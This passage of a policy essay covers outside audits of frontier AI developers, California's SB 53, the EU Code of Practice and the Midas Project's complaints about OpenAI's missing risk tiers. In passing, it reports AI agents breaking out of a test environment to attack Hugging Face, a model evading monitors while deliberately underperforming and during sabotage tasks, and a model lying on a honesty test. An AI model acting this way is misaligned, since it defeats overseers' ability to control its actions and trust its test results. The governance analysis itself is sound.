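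Reviewers also need the power to start an investigation. After OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR urged companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to establish what drove the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment had produced it. METR would prefer independent researchers to investigate, or at least to review the work. But if the company decides which incidents count as serious, it can keep the most embarrassing ones from those researchers. An outside investigator with access to the full record could choose which incidents to examine, much as the researchers in Gujarat chose which readings to recheck.

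### Paying reviewers without making them dependent

Philanthropists and AI companies currently provide most of the money for outside assessments. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources, including insurers, customers in regulated industries, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. A levy would be most like Gujarat's central fund, provided the companies paying it had no say in who received the money.

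The paper proposes several restrictions to apply until such a system exists. An auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, and lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit. People who move between auditing firms and AI companies should have to wait before working on audits that involve their former employer. Auditing firms should also avoid depending on a single client. In other professions, getting more than 10 or 15 percent of fees from one client can raise doubts about a firm's independence, but that limit may be impractical when only a few companies build the most advanced AI.

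Changing who pays would not be enough if the company could still refuse access to a reviewer it disliked. Factories in Gujarat had to accept the auditor they were assigned. An AI reviewer would need a similar guarantee of access, either from a law or from a multi-year contract that lets someone other than the company choose the reviewer.

### Secrecy, cost and scarce expertise

Developers reasonably worry that a reviewer might leak a model's weights or take one company's methods to a rival. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. AI auditors could work on the company's premises, using its computers, and divide the most sensitive material among several people. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware designed to protect both the model and the reviewer's tests, but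 so far only with small systems that nobody uses commercially.

Such measures protect the company but leave the public dependent on the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, should get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary for everyone else, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. They also want the auditor, like a financial auditor, to draw an unfavourable conclusion if the company withholds evidence without a good reason. Otherwise, companies would benefit from hiding their worst results.

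The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top levels could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford this, but a small company might abandon a product rather than pay, so it makes sense to require the most expensive audits only where the risk is greatest.

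Time may be a bigger obstacle for the leading companies. METR's first review of Anthropic took about ten weeks, a long delay for a product that is ready to launch. METR designed the *Frontier Risk Report* to avoid this delay by assessing companies periodically, regardless of what they are releasing. However, a dangerous model could come out between assessments, so serious changes would still need their own review.

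More funding would not immediately increase the number of experts. When Brundage and colleagues counted, METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues hope to train academics, who already have many of the technical skills, and to let lead auditors bring in specialists for subjects such as biology. Many experts own shares in AI companies or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would let these experts do narrow technical tasks if they disclosed the connection, but not lead an audit. They also warn that demanding audits faster than the profession can grow would encourage shoddy work.

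### Audits that turn into checklists

More rules for auditors might produce only more paperwork, as Power's work on auditing would predict. Companies tend to optimise for whatever the auditor measures, and a fixed list of tests for AI can become obsolete within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed but let auditors choose their methods and follow up anything suspicious. They also want companies to promise not to look at the auditor's private tests or train models on them.

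A good auditor can use this freedom well, but a lenient one could use it to choose easy tests, so someone has to check the auditors. The paper proposes an oversight body modelled on the one that inspects US financial auditors, with the power to set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors would need to check more than paperwork. Gujarat's auditors had the right degrees, current certificates and completed forms, and their false readings were discovered only when someone else measured the same chimneys again.

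## Laws that require documentation, and how developers respond

Outside review is still mostly voluntary, but the law now requires the largest developers to publish some of the documents that reviewers examine. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, lets each large developer write its own safety rules but requires the developer to follow them.

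### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law is also limited to catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. For example, a developer that hid a transcription model's failures in Welsh would not be breaking this law.

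The main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

| Duty | Who has it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of third parties |
| Changes to the framework | Large developers | Review it every year, and publish any material change with "a justification for that modification within 30 days" |
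| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model, publish its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer |
| Risk results in that report | Large developers | Add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" |
| Internal use | Large developers | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months |
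| Truthfulness | All frontier developers | Make no "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or how they manage it |

Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework.

A developer can put the whole transparency report in a system card, so a card can now be a legal document. But the law requires only summaries. The developer doesn't have to give the prompts, the number of attempts or the other details an outsider would need to repeat a test. The law doesn't require testing by anyone outside the company either, though the developer must disclose if no third party was involved.

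A developer may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Late amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also exempted false statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. That exemption would probably cover an honest mistake such as a wrong chart caption.

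### What Europe's regulator sees

The EU's AI Act requires more documentation than SB 53 but makes less of it public. Its rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Developers choose whether to sign the Code.

| Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation on design, training and testing | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, if they ask |
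| Information on what the model can and can't do | Companies that build products on it |
| Summary of the training data | The public |
| Safety and Security Framework (most capable models) | The AI Office |
| Safety and Security Model Report (most capable models) | The AI Office |

For the last two, signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The public may therefore not see some of the most useful entries. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Readers of OpenAI's o3 card did not have this information. The Code requires it in the Model Report, so the AI Office receives it even if no one else does.

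A regulator that can read the full argument and ask questions is in a better position than a member of the public with a 200-page card, but outsiders can't tell whether it has asked the right questions. The regulator can also impose much larger fines, of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

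California also keeps some documents confidential. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents to the state. It takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

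### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' safety promises, has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with several releases. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

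OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who read the same documents, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

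In May, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and named it as the framework that California law requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. OpenAI describes risk tiers 1 to 3.

In September, the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The group alleged at least three violations that year. The missing loss-of-control assessment drew the most attention because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July.

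The framework's text is looser than Nolan and Forlini's description of it as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories. OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and sets out none for harmful manipulation. It calls the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI that improves itself. It promises to publish "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting", but does not explicitly promise to print a tier in every card.

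The Midas Project has a better argument under SB 53. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harms are, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this for Astra, the law required it to publish summaries of the assessment and the result. If it did not, it needs to explain why an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for its most capable model.

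Readers lost almost no information about cyberattacks, because Tier 3 repeats the two conditions for the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI had announced that Astra was Critical. They lost more in the loss-of-control category. A Tier 2 model there matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection", even by software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, stayed undetected while deliberately doing badly on tests, and could sometimes get past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Without a tier, readers can't tell whether OpenAI would call that reliable evasion.

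OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This is only a partial answer, because the Preparedness Framework covers AI that improves itself, the only settled part of the loss-of-control tiers, but the Midas Project notes that it has no assessment for loss of control as such. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time.

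OpenAI does not appear to have changed its approach since. It revised the Astra card several times in September, correcting health scores and adding appendices on other products, but risk tiers do not appear in the change log up to 29 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still groups its assessments of dangerous abilities under the Preparedness Framework's three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

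OpenAI may have assigned Astra risk tiers in another document. It records its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it treats as another name for California's transparency report. But California requires a public document, while the EU's version goes to the AI Office. If OpenAI did assign Astra a tier for loss of control, European officials might have read it in a report that Californians could not see.

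### Do binding rules become vaguer?

If a company can be fined for breaking its own rules, its lawyers will prefer rules that are hard to break. A promise to have outsiders test every model would be easy to check. OpenAI instead writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it would comply even if it consulted none.

Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's documents fit the same pattern. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy was detailed but voluntary. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document for legal purposes, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. In February 2026 it dropped the voluntary policy's promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher writes for the Midas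 Project, so this is a critic's one-sided account.

The companies have a reasonable defence for keeping two documents. OpenAI says its voluntary framework is meant to develop with the science and sometimes goes beyond the law. A company might stop making ambitious promises if they all became enforceable, but under this arrangement nobody can enforce the more ambitious document.

A precise rule can embarrass the company that writes it. In August 2025, xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. The conflict was plain because xAI had given a number, whereas OpenAI's less exact wording led to an argument about what its rule meant.

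Precise rules can also pressure developers to reach favorable findings. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because acknowledging those capabilities could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

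But legal duties can't be the main cause of vagueness, because developers' frameworks were vague before those duties took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) appeared a month before SB 53 took effect. Every company it assessed scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the company's thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them.

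Regulation can also lead a company to make commitments it would not have chosen. The four risks in OpenAI's legal framework are the four that the EU's Code lists for developers to assess. Two of them, harmful manipulation and loss of control, are not categories in OpenAI's voluntary framework. The Midas Project could complain about a missing loss-of-control tier only because OpenAI had written such tiers down, and OpenAI probably wrote them because the Code lists loss of control.

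Gallagher therefore wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for company accounts in the United States. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has argued that SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength, since the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to know the best standard. A modest compromise would be to list the subjects that every framework must cover and require at least one measurable threshold for each, while letting companies choose the numbers.

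A company's own rule, however precise, protects the public only until the company changes it. SB 53 requires developers to publish a justification for a material change, but it doesn't require them to list every commitment they have weakened, and companies often omit these from their own accounts of what changed.

### Accuracy and silence

A developer that could be fined for a misleading statement has a reason to check it and also a reason to leave it out. There is some evidence that developers do both, though none of it isolates the effect of the law.

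The card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains a sign of greater candour. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating, but Gallagher found an acknowledgement on page 29 that these measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Without that acknowledgement, the introduction would have been much more misleading. SB 53 may have encouraged OpenAI to include it, but OpenAI had also disclosed an untested setting in its GPT-5 card in August 2025, before the governor signed the law.

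One example of silence is Google's release of an updated Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. The update scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then that Google had done additional ones and was satisfied with the model's safety. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, people used the model for a week without a card. Google may have just been in a hurry, so this doesn't show that it stayed silent for fear of liability.

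Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the law's ban on false statements would discourage companies from discussing catastrophic risk. One replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject. Another thought the penalty would do more good than harm as long as the law also forced companies to say something detailed. The second point matters more, because a company can avoid the ban by saying nothing unless the law requires it to speak. SB 53 requires a summary of the results but doesn't specify how detailed it must be, so a developer can often leave out the point a reader wants to check.

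Researchers could learn more by comparing cards from before and after January 2026, or from companies just above and just below the $500 million limit.

### When companies decide whether a law covers them

New York City has required publication for longer. Since July 2023, under Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to help choose among job applicants have had to get an independent bias audit of it every year. They must also post a summary of the audit online and tell applicants about the software.

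The audits report impact ratios. If the software selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these documents. The students found audit reports for 18 employers, or about 5 percent, and notices to applicants for 13. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8.

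The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer with no report might not use such software, might have decided that its software is exempt because a manager has the final say, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Employers with bad results could also stop using the software or decide that the law didn't apply, which may be why the published results look so good.

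The city did little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same 32. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such software to the city's helpline did not reach the right department, which may help explain why there were so few complaints.

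SB 53 should produce fewer missing documents, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and they announce their releases, so a watchdog can quickly notice a missing report. Judging whether a published document is complete and true is harder. The gap between one case and 17 is the more useful warning for that problem, because it shows how much a regulator can miss even when it knows which companies to examine.

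### Trusting first and checking afterwards

Singer and colleagues defend SB 53's approach. They argue that legislating too early may entrench bad rules for a technology lawmakers don't yet understand, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Because companies have most of the expertise, Singer and colleagues would let them design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and would give public bodies the power to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had earlier called this "trust but verify".

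Requiring documentation now, rather than waiting for perfect standards, lets outsiders see what is missing. The Midas Project could identify the missing tiers because OpenAI had been obliged to publish a framework, and researchers could count New York's missing audits because employers were supposed to post them. But both examples show that disclosure achieves little if nobody with legal power follows it up.

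California so far relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they use third parties, but it does not require even the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. According to their list of contributors, one has since joined Anthropic and another, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. A third now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential summaries.

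The Hugging Face attack exposed one of these gaps. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the attack did not trigger any disclosure duty under SB 53, and the public learned of OpenAI's part in it from OpenAI. The California Assembly had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The law's public reports are also due when a developer releases a model, and these models were still being tested. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

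That change would give the state more documents, but someone would still have to compare them with the company's records. The attorney general could start by asking OpenAI for the loss-of-control assessment of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's framework describes, and tell the public whether one exists.
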